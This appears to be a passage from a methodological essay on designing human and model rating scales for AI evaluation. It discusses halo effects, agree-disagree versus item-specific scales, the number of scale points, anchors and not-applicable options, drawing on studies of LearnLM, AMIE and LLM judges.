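Agreement on correctness seems to improve with sentence-level ratings, which makes sense because a physician can check a sentence about a drug dose against medical knowledge. But the researchers used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance would spread ratings evenly over the options. With three options, two raters who each marked 97% of sentences correct at random would score 0.91. The physicians found nearly everything correct, with average sentence-based scores between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1, so agreement may have improved partly because there were few errors to disagree about.

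The drop for relevance is easier to believe, because a sentence's relevance can depend on the question and the rest of the answer, and the physicians reported that rating sentences was harder when context mattered. Risks are also hard to rate by sentence, since a missing warning has no sentence to rate.

The same problem can arise when a writer splits an item. "The tutor's explanation addresses the student's mistake" could become one item about identifying the mistake and another about explaining the topic. A tutor could do both well without connecting the explanation to the mistake, and neither new item would measure that connection.

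Rating an answer sentence by sentence also took longer, at 460 seconds compared with 239 for rating it as a whole. Bologna and colleagues found that rating three sentences per answer gave results that correlated above 0.8 with those from six, and took about as long as a whole-answer rating. Krishna and colleagues found that rating half of the clauses preserved most of the ordering of the summaries. Evaluators who want finer ratings may therefore be able to save time by rating only a sample of the sentences or clauses.

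### One question for each label

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested something closer to splitting an item. In late 2022 they randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts for labelling 3,000 tweets. The first layout had "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" on a single screen, and people could choose both "hate speech" and "offensive language". The other four had separate questions for hate speech and offensive language. In two of these, people answered both questions about one tweet before moving to the next, and in the other two, they answered one question for up to 50 tweets before going through the same tweets again for the other.

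People using the single screen applied each label least often. They called 51.6% of tweets offensive and 26.8% hateful, compared with 54.4–59.0% and 28.2–33.5% when the questions were separate. Kern and colleagues suggest that some people stopped after choosing one label, or that seeing the labels together made them concentrate on the difference, but we can't tell which from the experiment. A rater who leaves a box unticked may have rejected the label or never considered it, whereas a separate yes-or-no question at least requires an answer.

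However, more labels are not necessarily better. The tweets had no agreed correct labels to compare against, and the researchers concluded that no layout was clearly best. Splitting also doesn't always change the results in the same direction. Moving from one screen to two, with hate speech first, lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive from 40.0% to 35.4% in an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), but raised it from 51.6% to 58.8% in the later experiment.

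The order of separate questions may also affect the ratings. When Kern and colleagues had people label a whole batch of tweets for hate speech first, those people later called 54.4% of the tweets offensive, compared with 59.0% when they labelled offensiveness first. Tiredness in the second pass might explain the difference, but the researchers didn't test this. They recommend using more than one layout so that the results don't all depend on a single design.

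### One impression behind every answer

Even when each item asks about only one quality, raters may not judge the qualities separately. A rater's general impression of an output can influence every answer. This is called the *halo effect*, a term the psychologist Edward Thorndike introduced in 1920. It is one possible reason AMIE's explanations received nearly identical ratings on five qualities.

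Hosking and colleagues tested for halo effects by sometimes showing raters a response that the same model had written for another request. Such a response deserves a low rating for relevance, but it is no more likely than usual to contain false statements or contradict itself. Raters still marked these responses down for both faults, although they had been told to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request and to keep the criteria separate. Some raters may have counted statements about the wrong subject as factually wrong, but that would hardly explain why they also reported more contradictions.

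In a second experiment, the researchers secretly instructed models to answer cautiously or assertively, then had crowd workers check the responses for errors. The researchers also checked 300 of the responses themselves. The table shows the percentage of responses in which each group found a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
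| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the response style where the researchers found the most. The researchers weren't neutral judges, and they checked only about 60 responses in each style, so their ordering is uncertain. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to dismiss. The instructions told workers to look facts up, and the item asked only whether the response was factually incorrect, so splitting it further would not have helped.

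High agreement between raters does not show that their ratings are accurate either. In the first experiment, agreement beyond chance on factual errors was 0.64, which the researchers considered good. But if confident prose reassures most raters, they will miss the same mistakes and so agree with one another.

Length may have had a similar effect in the medical study. Physicians who rated whole answers gave the human answers 0.78 for correctness, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4's and 0.93 for Llama's, but the human answers scored 0.99 when physicians rated single sentences. The human answers were shorter, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook brevity for lower quality. Some short answers may also have been misleading as a whole because of what they left out, which would not show up in ratings of single sentences.

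One remedy is to collect each rating in a separate task. In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) had crowd workers rate 300 short texts that three early systems had generated from structured data. The correlation between naturalness and overall quality was 0.54 when workers rated everything in one task on a six-point scale, but −0.01 with separate tasks. Agreement between raters on overall quality also improved, from 0.02 to 0.41.

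Separating the tasks didn't lower every correlation. The correlation between informativeness and overall quality rose from 0.00 to 0.54 on the same scale, and it also rose with the two other rating methods. The researchers attributed this link to raters seeing the source data in both tasks. They had hidden the data when raters judged naturalness, so hiding it may have mattered as much as separating the tasks. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a larger comparison of 21 systems that used both precautions. Separation is useful because it removes one false reason for the scores to match, but a low correlation isn't the goal, since a system that writes well may also get its facts right.

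In Hosking and colleagues' data, people who had just checked a response for errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who had not. If an overall item such as "as good as a very good human tutor" comes after 25 specific statements, those statements may therefore influence the answer. If it comes first, the rater's overall judgment could influence the specific ratings, so the cleanest solution is to give the overall item to different raters.

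Using separate raters for each quality adds a lot of reading when conversations are long. If the LearnLM team had used different experts for each of its five groups of statements and for the overall items, it would have needed six times as many readings of every transcript. A compromise that requires less reading is to use separate raters only for the quality most at risk, such as the factual accuracy of a tutor that always sounds confident, and only if a pilot suggests that halo is distorting the ratings.

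## Choosing the number of points and the words on the scale

A statement about only one thing can still produce an ambiguous rating if the answer options don't fit it. One of LearnLM's agree-disagree items was "The tutor's responses are an appropriate length for the student." A rater should disagree whether the tutor sends one curt line at a time or a whole page. Two such tutors could both average 2.5 out of 7, and their developers couldn't tell from the ratings whether to make the responses longer or shorter.

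### Agreement or the quality itself

Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, use statements about health to explain the problem. People can disagree that their health is "fair" because it is better or because it is worse, but they can disagree that it is "excellent" only because it is worse. The problem therefore arises when a statement describes the middle of a range, as statements containing the word "appropriate" often do. For example, raters can disagree with LearnLM's statement that explanations are "appropriate for the level of the student" because the explanations are too hard or too easy. "Clear and easy to follow" doesn't have this problem, because a response can hardly be too clear.

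LearnLM uses two statements to rate how readily a tutor shares information: the tutor "does not give away answers too quickly", and it "does not withhold information unproductively". Tutors make both mistakes, and one educator in the study found LearnLM "too reticent to help by giving answers". A single item-specific scale from "much too soon" to "much too late" could replace the pair, but it would be unclear where to place a tutor that gave one answer away and withheld another.

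The word "strongly" is also ambiguous. Some people use it to report an extreme quality, and others use it to report certainty. Suppose a rater is sure that a tutor's feedback was only moderately encouraging. If the item says that the tutor gives feedback "in an encouraging way", the rater might choose a point near the middle, or might choose "strongly disagree" because they are sure the description is wrong.

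Survey researchers call the tendency to agree with any statement *acquiescence*. Saris and colleagues cite more than a hundred studies of it and give three explanations. Some people are agreeable by temperament, some defer to a researcher who seems to believe the statement, and some satisfice, stopping at the first reason to accept it. The third explanation seems especially likely when raters have a long transcript. In the programming conversation, a rater looking for support for "The tutor guides the student to discover their own mistakes" will find the tutor's early question. Given "The tutor tells the student what the mistake is", the same rater will find the corrected line. Longer conversations contain more possible reasons to agree, so this kind of acquiescence may raise some systems' scores more than others.

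Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer (2005), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options*, compared agree-disagree and item-specific questions in two Dutch surveys. In the first, people answered three questions about voting in agree-disagree form before the 1998 election and in item-specific form after it. On the importance of voting, the item-specific question had a reliability of 0.88, compared with 0.46 for a positive agree-disagree statement and 0.36 for one containing "not". On feeling ashamed of not voting, the figures were 0.87, 0.61 and 0.44. The third question was unreliable in every form. The agree-disagree questions came after 26 others and the item-specific ones after only four, so tiredness could explain part of the gap.

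In the second survey, 409 people answered three agree-disagree questions about politics, then item-specific versions about an hour later, and then the agree-disagree questions again, all in one interview. The researchers estimated the *quality* of each question, which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from the opinion itself. Quality is the question's reliability multiplied by a narrow kind of validity, the share of the consistent variation that doesn't come from the answer format.

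| Question | Agree-disagree, first time | Item-specific | Agree-disagree, second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics seems too complicated | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Could take an active role in a political group | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Understands political questions well | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Practice may have helped, since the agree-disagree questions did better the second time. The item-specific questions came in between, so the fairest comparison is with the average of the other two columns, which is about 0.69, 0.81 and 0.72. The item-specific questions still score higher on all three. The 2010 paper extended the comparison to the European Social Survey, which interviews random samples of people in many countries. For example, some people said how far they agreed that doctors "usually" discuss a treatment with the patient, and others said how often doctors do so. Agree-disagree questions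 again had much lower quality.

Reviews of the wider literature differ on whether item-specific scales are better than agree-disagree scales. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* reports that they measure better, but four of the five works it cites for this have at least one author from the 2010 paper. Dykema and colleagues (2022), in a review of 20 experiments for *Research in Social and Administrative Pharmacy*, counted five studies in which item-specific questions were more reliable, two in which agree-disagree questions were, and two with no difference. The University of Wisconsin's survey centre (UWSC) likewise calls the evidence "more mixed than one might expect". A count of studies doesn't reflect how large or careful each one was, but it does show that item-specific questions aren't always more reliable.

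Most of this research is about people's own opinions, so the size of any benefit for rating AI outputs is uncertain. Regardless of that research, two-sided qualities need a scale that names both directions, because raters can disagree with a statement for opposite reasons and collecting more ratings won't show which reason they had. For one-sided qualities such as clarity, an item-specific scale is still better in a new questionnaire, but an evaluator with years of agree-disagree ratings has less reason to switch.

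Item-specific scales take more work to write, and raters have to read a new set of options for each item. This extra work matters less here than in an ordinary survey, where people see each question once. LearnLM's average rater, for example, answered the same statements for nearly 30 conversations. A more serious drawback is that item-specific scores are hard to combine. LearnLM could average nine statements into a score for cognitive load because all nine had the same options and agreement always favoured the tutor, but it would not be meaningful to average a 5 for "very clear" with a 5 for "slightly too long".

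The LearnLM team used both agreement scales and scales worded to fit the question. The educators who played students rated how warm and how competent each tutor was from "not at all" to "extremely", and how willing they were to keep using it from "very unwilling" to "very willing". Only the experts who judged the teaching answered every item on an agreement scale.

Evaluators who keep agree-disagree items sometimes reverse half of the statements so that acquiescence cancels out. People who agree with everything then get an average score in the middle of the scale, whether or not that reflects their opinion. Reversing a statement by inserting "not" also leads to more errors. In one experiment that Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer describe, people misjudged 35% of statements such as "6 is not an even number", compared with 2% of statements without "not". Four of LearnLM's statements contain "not"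 or "no". To report that a tutor refused a reasonable question, a rater has to disagree that it "does not refuse to answer any reasonable questions". Raters would find it easier to answer how many reasonable questions the tutor refused.

### Five points or seven

More points let raters record finer distinctions, but each added point helps less. If raters' judgements are spread evenly over a range, and the scale divides that range into *k* equal parts, the answers keep 1 − 1/*k*² of the variance in the judgements. That is 75% with two points, 89% with three, 96% with five, 98% with seven and 99% with eleven. The gain from five points to seven is small compared with the errors that raters make anyway.

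Seven points are more useful when the outputs are all of similar quality. If every output falls in the top two-fifths of the range, as is common with good systems, a five-point scale has only two points left to separate them and keeps 75% of the variation. A seven-point scale has nearly three and keeps about 89%. But extra points don't help if the top point is too easy to reach. A more demanding description of the top point would have been a better remedy for AMIE's near-perfect ratings on the presenting complaint than two more points below it.

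*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) reviewed some of the studies of how many points to use with people and found the results inconclusive. In some studies, adding points made answers to related questions more consistent, but in others very fine scales made answers less reliable. People may also ignore the extra points. In the Dutch voting survey, more than 80% of people chose one of the two end points when they agreed or disagreed with a statement about feeling ashamed, while 59% did so on the item-specific scale. When so many answers are at the ends, the number of points between them makes little difference. The researchers caution that more extreme labels, such as "very strongly agree", would probably have led many of these people to choose points nearer the middle.

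In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students rate 150 items, including summaries and chatbot answers, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The reliability of the group's average rating was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 respectively. However, averaging over 12 people hides most of their individual errors, and few evaluators can afford 12 raters per output. The Spearman-Brown formula gives an estimated reliability of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for one person. Reliability was lowest on the 0-to-10 scale, so it didn't steadily rise or fall as the range widened. The students could also use fractions, so someone on the 0-to-5 scale could answer 3.7. The experiment therefore tested the range of the numbers and doesn't show whether people do better with five points or seven.

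The evidence for any one number is weak, so the writer should choose the number that suits the item. Seven points suit a quality that can be wrong in either direction, because they allow three degrees of error on each side and a midpoint for getting it right. They also suit comparisons such as LearnLM's, in which experts rated each pair of tutors from "first tutor was much better" to "second tutor was much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

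For a one-sided quality, five points are usually enough. Nearly everyone puts "not at all", "slightly", "moderately", "very" and "extremely" in the same order, but it is hard to add two more words without some raters ordering them differently. Some items need even fewer points. A tutor either contradicts itself or doesn't, so raters could report whether this happened never, once or more than once, instead of using the seven-point scale that LearnLM has for "The tutor avoids contradicting information from earlier parts of the conversation".

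The writer can test a scale by describing an output that deserves each point. If the writer can't explain how a 5 differs from a 6, raters will have to decide for themselves, and two raters may decide differently.

Changing the number of points on a scale, like rewording an item, means that new scores can't be compared directly with old ones. When a questionnaire goes from five points to seven, as LearnLM's did, an analyst can convert the old scores with the formula 1 + 6(*x* − 1)/4, which turns a 4 into 5.5. But this assumes that people who chose 4 on the five-point scale would have split evenly between 5 and 6 on the seven-point one, and the only way to check is to have some raters use both scales.

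### Which points need words

Some scales have words only at the ends, some also have them in the middle, and some have them at every point. The LearnLM team gave its experts scales with words only at the ends, but gave the educators who played students a label for every level of agreement. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents wrote better plans for a lung-cancer study when they had access to a package of research skills. They defined the ends and the middle of each scale (points 1, 4 and 7) for the people who rated the plans.

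| Point | LearnLM, educators playing students | LearnLM, experts | Yao and colleagues, quality | Yao and colleagues, workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree | Very poor / strongly disagree | Incoherent or poorly integrated |
| 2 | Disagree | | | |
| 3 | Somewhat disagree | | | |
| 4 | Neither agree nor disagree | | Neutral or partially acceptable | Partially coherent |
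| 5 | Somewhat agree | | | |
| 6 | Agree | | | |
| 7 | Strongly agree | Strongly agree | Excellent / strongly agree | Highly coherent and well integrated |

LearnLM labels every point on its scale, so the order is clear and raters don't have to guess whether 5 is favourable. But the labels only show how much a rater agrees with a statement, which can combine how strongly and how often the tutor did something. Two raters can both "somewhat agree" that a tutor gave encouraging feedback when one thinks it was mildly encouraging throughout and the other thinks it was warmly encouraging but only once.

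The workflow anchors in the last column are better because they describe the work itself. The quality anchors are less successful because they combine two scales, one running from poor to excellent and the other from disagreement to agreement. A rater with no view and a rater who found the work half good would both choose the midpoint. A fourth set of anchors, for how risky the work seemed, has the midpoint "Moderate or uncertain risk", so a reviewer who has established that the risk is moderate also gives the same answer as one who has no idea how large it is.

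There are good reasons to avoid an anchor with two meanings, but this study doesn't show how much such anchors contributed to its poor agreement. Yao and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect, and got −0.15 for the two experts' ratings of overall quality. But the experts differed by only 0.67 points on average. With 21 outputs of similar quality, even small differences between raters can outweigh the differences between outputs. The researchers also list too little training and the difficulty of judging such plans as possible causes. Among the non-expert reviewers, agreement was higher on risk (0.45), where the midpoint had two meanings, than on workflow (0.03), which had clearer anchors.

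The numbers printed beside the points also affect answers. Jo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, although the words at the ends were the same. People apparently took the negative numbers to mean the opposite of the quality, and 0 on the other scale to mean its absence. In another experiment, renumbering a scale from 1 to 7 as −3 to +3 moved answers towards the positive end. A rater scoring how encouraging a tutor is may reserve −3 for one that insults the student. Negative numbers are therefore a poor fit when the low end of the scale is meant to show that a quality is absent, and a scale with words at every point may not need to show raters numbers.

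The two sides of a comparison scale should also match. *LearnLM* prints two of the questions that educators answered after playing students with three options in favour of the second tutor but only two in favour of the first. This may be a misprint, because the paper elsewhere describes these ratings as seven-point. If raters saw the uneven version, the random order of the tutors would have stopped it from favouring one system, but a rater who thought the first tutor was much better could not have said so.

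### Converting a statement step by step

For a statement such as "The tutor's responses are an appropriate length for the student", a survey can replace agreement labels with descriptions that raters can check against a transcript.

The writer first decides where on the scale the best answer lies. This item rates length against what the student needs, so the best answer is in the middle. The student preparing for a class on *Hamlet* tells the tutor to be quick, so three paragraphs might be too long for that student but right for another. The new question should mention both ways the length could be wrong, so that it doesn't suggest an answer: "For this student, were the tutor's responses too short, too long or the right length?"

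Next, the writer decides whether the scale will measure how often a problem occurs or how severe it is. For example, one tutor could send one enormous message among ten good ones, while another could be slightly wordy every time. If the scale combined frequency and severity, its anchors would be compound, and neither tutor would clearly fit any one point. Raters can judge frequency more consistently, although a frequency scale treats a slightly long message and an enormous one alike.

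After making those decisions, the writer can describe the two ends and the middle of the scale, then set the limits of the points in between so that there are no gaps.

| Point | Label | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly too short | More than half of the responses should have been longer |
| 2 | Often too short | More than a quarter, but no more than half, should have been longer |
| 3 | Occasionally too short | At least one, but no more than a quarter, should have been longer |
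| 4 | Right length throughout | No response should have been longer or shorter |
| 5 | Occasionally too long | At least one, but no more than a quarter, should have been shorter |
| 6 | Often too long | More than a quarter, but no more than half, should have been shorter |
| 7 | Mostly too long | More than half of the responses should have been shorter |

Finally, the writer tries the scale on some conversations that are hard to rate. Suppose a tutor sends 11 messages, and eight are fine but three are too long. Three is just over a quarter of 11, so the answer is "often too long". On the old scale, one rater might have somewhat agreed because most of the messages were fine, and another might have somewhat disagreed because of the three long ones.

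A tutor that sends two messages that are too short and three that are too long is harder to rate. The scale has no point for this mix, so the instructions need a rule, such as rating the fault that affected more messages or, in a tie, the one that held the student back more. The rating then leaves out the smaller fault. If many conversations in a pilot are mixed, it would be better to ask separate questions about messages that were too short and messages that were too long.

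The new item also needs a different summary. If half of a tutor's conversations get a 1 and half get a 7, the average is 4, which looks perfect. The evaluator should instead report the shares of conversations rated below and above 4.

Writing this much detail for all 29 of LearnLM's statements would be excessive. It is most worthwhile for two-sided qualities, for items that will be used to choose between systems, and for items on which raters disagreed in a pilot. For other items, a short label at every point is usually enough.

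### What a rating in the middle means

A 4 is the best possible answer on the new length scale, but on an agree-disagree scale it could mean that the tutor was mediocre, that its good and bad moments balanced out, that the rater couldn't judge, or that the statement didn't apply. The first two are ratings of the output. The third is a don't-know response and the fourth a not-applicable response, but all four look the same in the data.

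Choosing 4 when a statement doesn't apply can reverse a comparison. For example, one LearnLM statement is that the tutor "responds effectively if the student becomes frustrated or discouraged". Suppose that two tutors both deserve a 6 whenever a student becomes frustrated, and that raters choose 4 when no student does. If the first tutor's students become frustrated in 40% of conversations, its average is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8. If the second tutor's students become frustrated in 80% of conversations, its average is 5.6, so the tutor that frustrates students more often gets the higher score.

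The most important protection against raters choosing the midpoint when an item doesn't apply is a "not applicable" option that is separate from the scale and has no number. The midpoint's wording also matters, because raters with nothing to report can easily choose "neutral", "neither" or "uncertain", but to choose "moderately effective" they would have to believe that the tutor was moderately effective. The instructions can also include an example of a conversation where the midpoint is right and another where "not applicable" is right.

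LearnLM's experts could choose a separate "not applicable" option, but they then had to select a reason and write a short explanation. Choosing 4 took one click, and no words beside it discouraged its use, so a tired rater could easily have chosen 4 instead. To look for this, an evaluator can check whether ratings of 4 are unusually common in conversations that other raters marked "not applicable".

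Another approach is to use an even number of points, so that raters can't choose the middle to avoid committing to a side. This removes one ambiguous answer but leaves raters who would have used it without an accurate choice, and they may scatter over the two central points. An even number also can't work for two-sided qualities, which need a middle. There is little reason to use one on a one-sided item-specific scale, since "moderately clear" is a level of clarity between "slightly" and "very".

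### When a model does the rating

Many evaluators now have AI models rate outputs alongside or instead of people, and the choice of scale affects the models' ratings too. Li and colleagues gave the same 150 items to six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Agreement between the models' average and the students' average was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.840 on the 0 to 100 scale. Changing the range alone could therefore make a team's model judges look like better or worse substitutes for people.

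The best scale varied by task. For answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot questions, the scale from 0 to 10 gave the highest agreement with people, at 0.570, against 0.517 for the shorter scale and 0.470 for the longer one. Each task had only 25 items, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The models were least reliable when rating subjective qualities. When one model scored the same statements for toxicity on all three scales, its scores agreed at 0.949 on average, compared with 0.740 for chatbot answers. Scores for summaries also differed from model to model, and the reliability of the models' combined score was 0.573, compared with 0.930 for the students. The students' figure is higher partly because there were twice as many students as models, but by the Spearman-Brown formula six students would still have reached about 0.87.

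Jo and colleagues tested five newer models, all smaller or cheaper versions, on 11,700 texts and 16 scales. The models scored news sentences for political leaning, film reviews for sentiment and online comments for toxicity. Each comparison changed one feature of the scale: the number of points, whether the model could use fractions, or whether the numbers went below zero. On average, a change shifted scores by about a tenth of the range and moved about a fifth of the texts into a different third of the scale (low, middle or high).

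Rounding explains some of this. If scores are spread evenly, rounding them to a three-point scale moves them by an average of 0.125 of the range, which is close to the 0.146 the researchers found when they switched between fractions and whole numbers on that scale. On a 21-point scale, rounding should move scores by only about 0.013, but they moved by 0.078. Ordinary variation between two runs of a model may explain part of the rest.

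Toxicity was the most sensitive quality, with 29% to 40% of comments changing category. On scales that went below zero, the models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic", although the prompt defined it as the middle, and so they put more comments in the highest third. People similarly tend to read negative numbers as the opposite of a quality. A detailed rubric barely changed how far scores moved. No people used the 16 scales, so these results can't show whether human raters would change their answers as often.

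A team that checks a model judge against people should give both the same scale with the same anchors. Jo and colleagues also recommend repeating the analysis on at least one other scale. If the ranking of two systems reverses when the scale runs from 1 to 7 instead of 1 to 5, the evaluator shouldn't report a winner.

The number of points has a different effect when ratings are used as training data. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings of AI responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany on a five-point agree-disagree scale. They then trained seven small models to be less toxic, using three versions of the toxicity ratings. One version kept all five points, one merged them into disagree, neutral and agree, and one dropped the neutral answers, leaving only disagree and agree. Toxicity fell by 0.242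 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two, so the reduction was about 22% larger with five points than with two.

Everyone in that study answered on a five-point scale, and the researchers shortened the scales afterwards. The result is a good reason for developers to keep the detail they have already collected, but it doesn't show that people rate more accurately with five options than with two. The two-option version also contained fewer ratings because it left out the neutral answers, and that may have made it less useful for training as much as the loss of detail did.

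## Designing a not-applicable option

A separate "not applicable" option keeps raters from choosing the midpoint when they have nothing to rate, but it becomes as hard to interpret as the midpoint if they use it for several purposes. Designing one well requires knowing why a rater might be unable to give a number.

### Why a rater may have no number to give

The table lists six situations that could make a rater hesitate. The examples are based mostly on LearnLM's statements and scenarios.

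| Situation | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The occasion never arose | The item is about responding to frustration, and an undergraduate preparing for a debate stays cheerful throughout | Not applicable |
| The behaviour would have been wrong | The item is about expressing uncertainty, and the tutor is checking a simple sum that the student got right | Not applicable |
| The tutor should have done it and didn't | The item is about feedback, and the tutor ignores a term that the student dropped while multiplying two polynomials | A low rating |
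| The rater lacks the knowledge | The item is about accuracy, and a literature teacher is reading an explanation of Python code | Don't know |
| The transcript doesn't show it | The item is about replying promptly, and the transcript has no times | Don't know, and the writer should give the item to someone else |
| The item is unclear | The item is about engagement with "the material", and the student has no document to study | The writer should fix the item |

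The third situation is the easiest to misreport. A rater who finds no feedback in a transcript may conclude that there is nothing to rate, even though a tutor who gives no feedback on a mistake has done about as badly as possible. Raters can avoid this error by asking whether a good tutor would have given feedback at that point. If so, the missing feedback deserves a low rating.

Asking the same question shows why the second situation is different. In one LearnLM scenario, the task is to add 2*x*³ − 5*x*² + 3*x* − 1 and *x*² + 4*x* − 2. The answer is 2*x*³ − 4*x*² + 7*x* − 3, and a good tutor wouldn't express doubt about it, especially to this student, who has little confidence. "Not applicable" is accurate here, but it gives the tutor no credit for its restraint. To measure whether a tutor expresses doubt at the right times, an evaluator needs an item that counts restraint as a success.

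Evaluators can often prevent don't-know responses by choosing raters carefully. *LearnLM* assigned scenarios to its experts at random, so some of them probably had to review subjects they didn't teach. The item on accuracy begins "To the best of my knowledge", so a literature teacher can give an explanation of Python a perfect score by strongly agreeing that it contains no errors, only because they know of none. When the team tried its method on medical subjects, it recruited teaching physicians as raters.

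Some information is unavailable to every rater who only reads the conversation. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, educators who played students complained that one tutor was slow, and one reported a ten-minute wait. An expert reading the conversation later couldn't see such a delay unless the interface displayed times. If an item about speed had a don't-know option, these experts would all choose it, so the item belongs in the questionnaire for the people who had the conversations.

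Unclear items can also produce misleading "not applicable" answers. LearnLM's experts rated whether the tutor "promotes active engagement with the material". The *Hamlet* scenario supplies no document, so one rater might take "the material" to mean the play and give a rating, while another might take it to mean an attached file and choose "not applicable". If such answers were concentrated in scenarios without documents, the writer would know to reword "the material".

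### LearnLM's option and its three reasons

In 2024, LearnLM's experts could mark any of the 29 statements "Not applicable" if they selected one of three reasons and wrote a short explanation. *LearnLM* doesn't report how often experts used the option or how the analysis treated those answers, so the results can't show how well it worked. The design still has an advantage over a plain "Not applicable" button, because each reason gives an analyst something different to check.

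The first reason is "It would not make sense for the tutor to do this in this conversation". Whether it applies should depend mostly on the scenario, which was the same for both tutors in a pair. If nearly every expert selects it for one statement in one scenario, the team can drop that statement from that scenario. If an expert selects it for only one tutor of a pair, their explanation may show what the tutor or the student did differently.

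Experts could instead answer that the tutor "had no opportunity" to do what the statement described. The tutor may have caused this itself, for example by giving the full solution before the student could try. An analyst should therefore compare how often each tutor received this answer and read some of the transcripts.

The last choice is "Another reason". The written explanation is essential here because it is the only place where an expert can report that they don't know the subject or don't understand the statement. After reading enough of these explanations, an analyst can add the common ones to the list of reasons.

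The first two reasons overlap. If a student makes no mistakes, it wouldn't make sense for the tutor to guide the student to discover them, and the tutor also has no opportunity to do so. Experts could reasonably select either reason, so if two tutors differ in how often each reason appears, that may reflect only which reason their raters tend to choose. The written explanations would help to sort this out, but someone would have to read them all.

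Other cases fit neither reason. One statement is that the tutor's use of "narratives, case studies, or analogies effectively illustrates key concepts". Suppose a tutor explains Yorick's skull without any of these, although an analogy would have helped. Using one would have made sense, and the tutor had the opportunity. The expert can give a low rating, which seems to mean the analogy was bad, or choose "Another reason". The list also has no option for cases where the tutor itself removed the opportunity, rather than the opportunity never coming up.

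The option appeared even on statements that apply to every conversation, such as those about response length. Only nine of the 29 statements depend on something that may not happen, counting those with the conditions and presuppositions identified earlier, plus the item on constructive feedback. Putting the option everywhere keeps the layout consistent and catches problems the writers didn't foresee, which is valuable in a pilot. In the main study, however, it lets raters avoid questions they could always answer.

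The 2025 study kept the three reasons, but its description mentions the text field only for "Another reason". If the team made this change, experts could choose either of the other reasons with two clicks and no typing. That would have made "not applicable" less tiring to use, but it would also have prevented analysts from checking whether experts understood the first two reasons in the same way.

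### AMIE's three answers in one

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), a study by the developers of the medical chatbot AMIE, gave raters a single option for several of these situations. It compared an early version of AMIE with 20 primary care physicians. Actors played patients in 149 scenarios and had two text consultations for each, one with AMIE and one with a physician, without knowing which was which. Specialist physicians then rated the consultations. On ten items about taking the patient's history and explaining information, they could choose "Cannot rate / Does not apply / Doctor did not perform this" instead of a point on the five-point scale.

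This answer option is itself compound, because a specialist can use it to record three different judgments. Suppose that AMIE never asks about family history in three consultations. The first patient has a sprained ankle, so the question is not applicable. The second has chest pain, and a family history of heart disease could have been important, so not asking is a serious omission. The third has an unusual complaint, and the specialist isn't sure whether family history matters, which is a "don't know" response.

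The not-applicable option also lets a doctor do better by omitting something than by doing it badly. A doctor who asks one clumsy question about family history might get a 2, while one who never asks may get no rating. On the item about explaining information comprehensively, the lowest point is "Omits important information". Both that point and the not-applicable option would fit a doctor who explained nothing, and the rubric has no rule for which one specialists should choose.

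In 2026, Brodeur and colleagues used the same ten items with real patients in Boston and kept the option word for word, including its reference to a "Doctor", although the questions were now about the AI. The panel's combined answer for family history was "N/A" in 43 of 98 conversations, compared with three for past medical history and four for medication history. Brodeur and colleagues interpret this to mean the physicians found it acceptable to omit family history in those 43 cases.

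That interpretation is plausible because the same physicians rated AMIE's general information gathering as good or excellent in 95 of the 98 conversations. But the option doesn't contain the word "acceptable", and a physician who thought AMIE should have asked could also have chosen it. A developer therefore can't use those 43 responses to decide whether AMIE needs to ask about family history more often.

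The patients' questionnaires changed slightly more. In 2024, the actors could answer "Cannot rate / Does not apply" to many of their questions. The 2026 survey kept this as a single option but added "Not Sure" to two yes-or-no questions, which asked whether patients were confident in the chatbot's ability to provide care and whether they would use it again. Patients who were undecided could now say so without implying that the question didn't apply, but those who didn't have enough information to judge could still choose either "Not Sure" or "Cannot rate / Does not apply".

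More than 20% of the patients chose the merged option on each of four questions, including both of those. Brodeur and colleagues explain that the four questions were less relevant to the study because AMIE prepared patients for an appointment and didn't treat them. This makes sense for the question about involving the patient in treatment decisions, but it is less convincing for the one about willingness to use the chatbot again, which applies to anyone who has used it. Some of the patients who chose the merged option on that question may have meant that they couldn't say.

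### Four ways to decide whether an item applies

In both these questionnaires, raters decide whether an item applies while choosing a rating. An evaluator could instead ask this in a separate question, decide it before rating begins, or require a rating for every item.

| Design | Who decides | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A button beside the scale | The rater, while rating | Rare or unforeseen cases | Different raters use it for different reasons |
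| A filter question first | The rater, before rating | Events that raters can see in the transcript | Adds questions, and "no" can become a way to skip work |
| Applicability fixed in advance | The researcher | Facts about the scenario or the system's access to information | Misses what happens during the conversation |
| No way out | Nobody | Qualities that every output has | Produces ratings of things that never happened |

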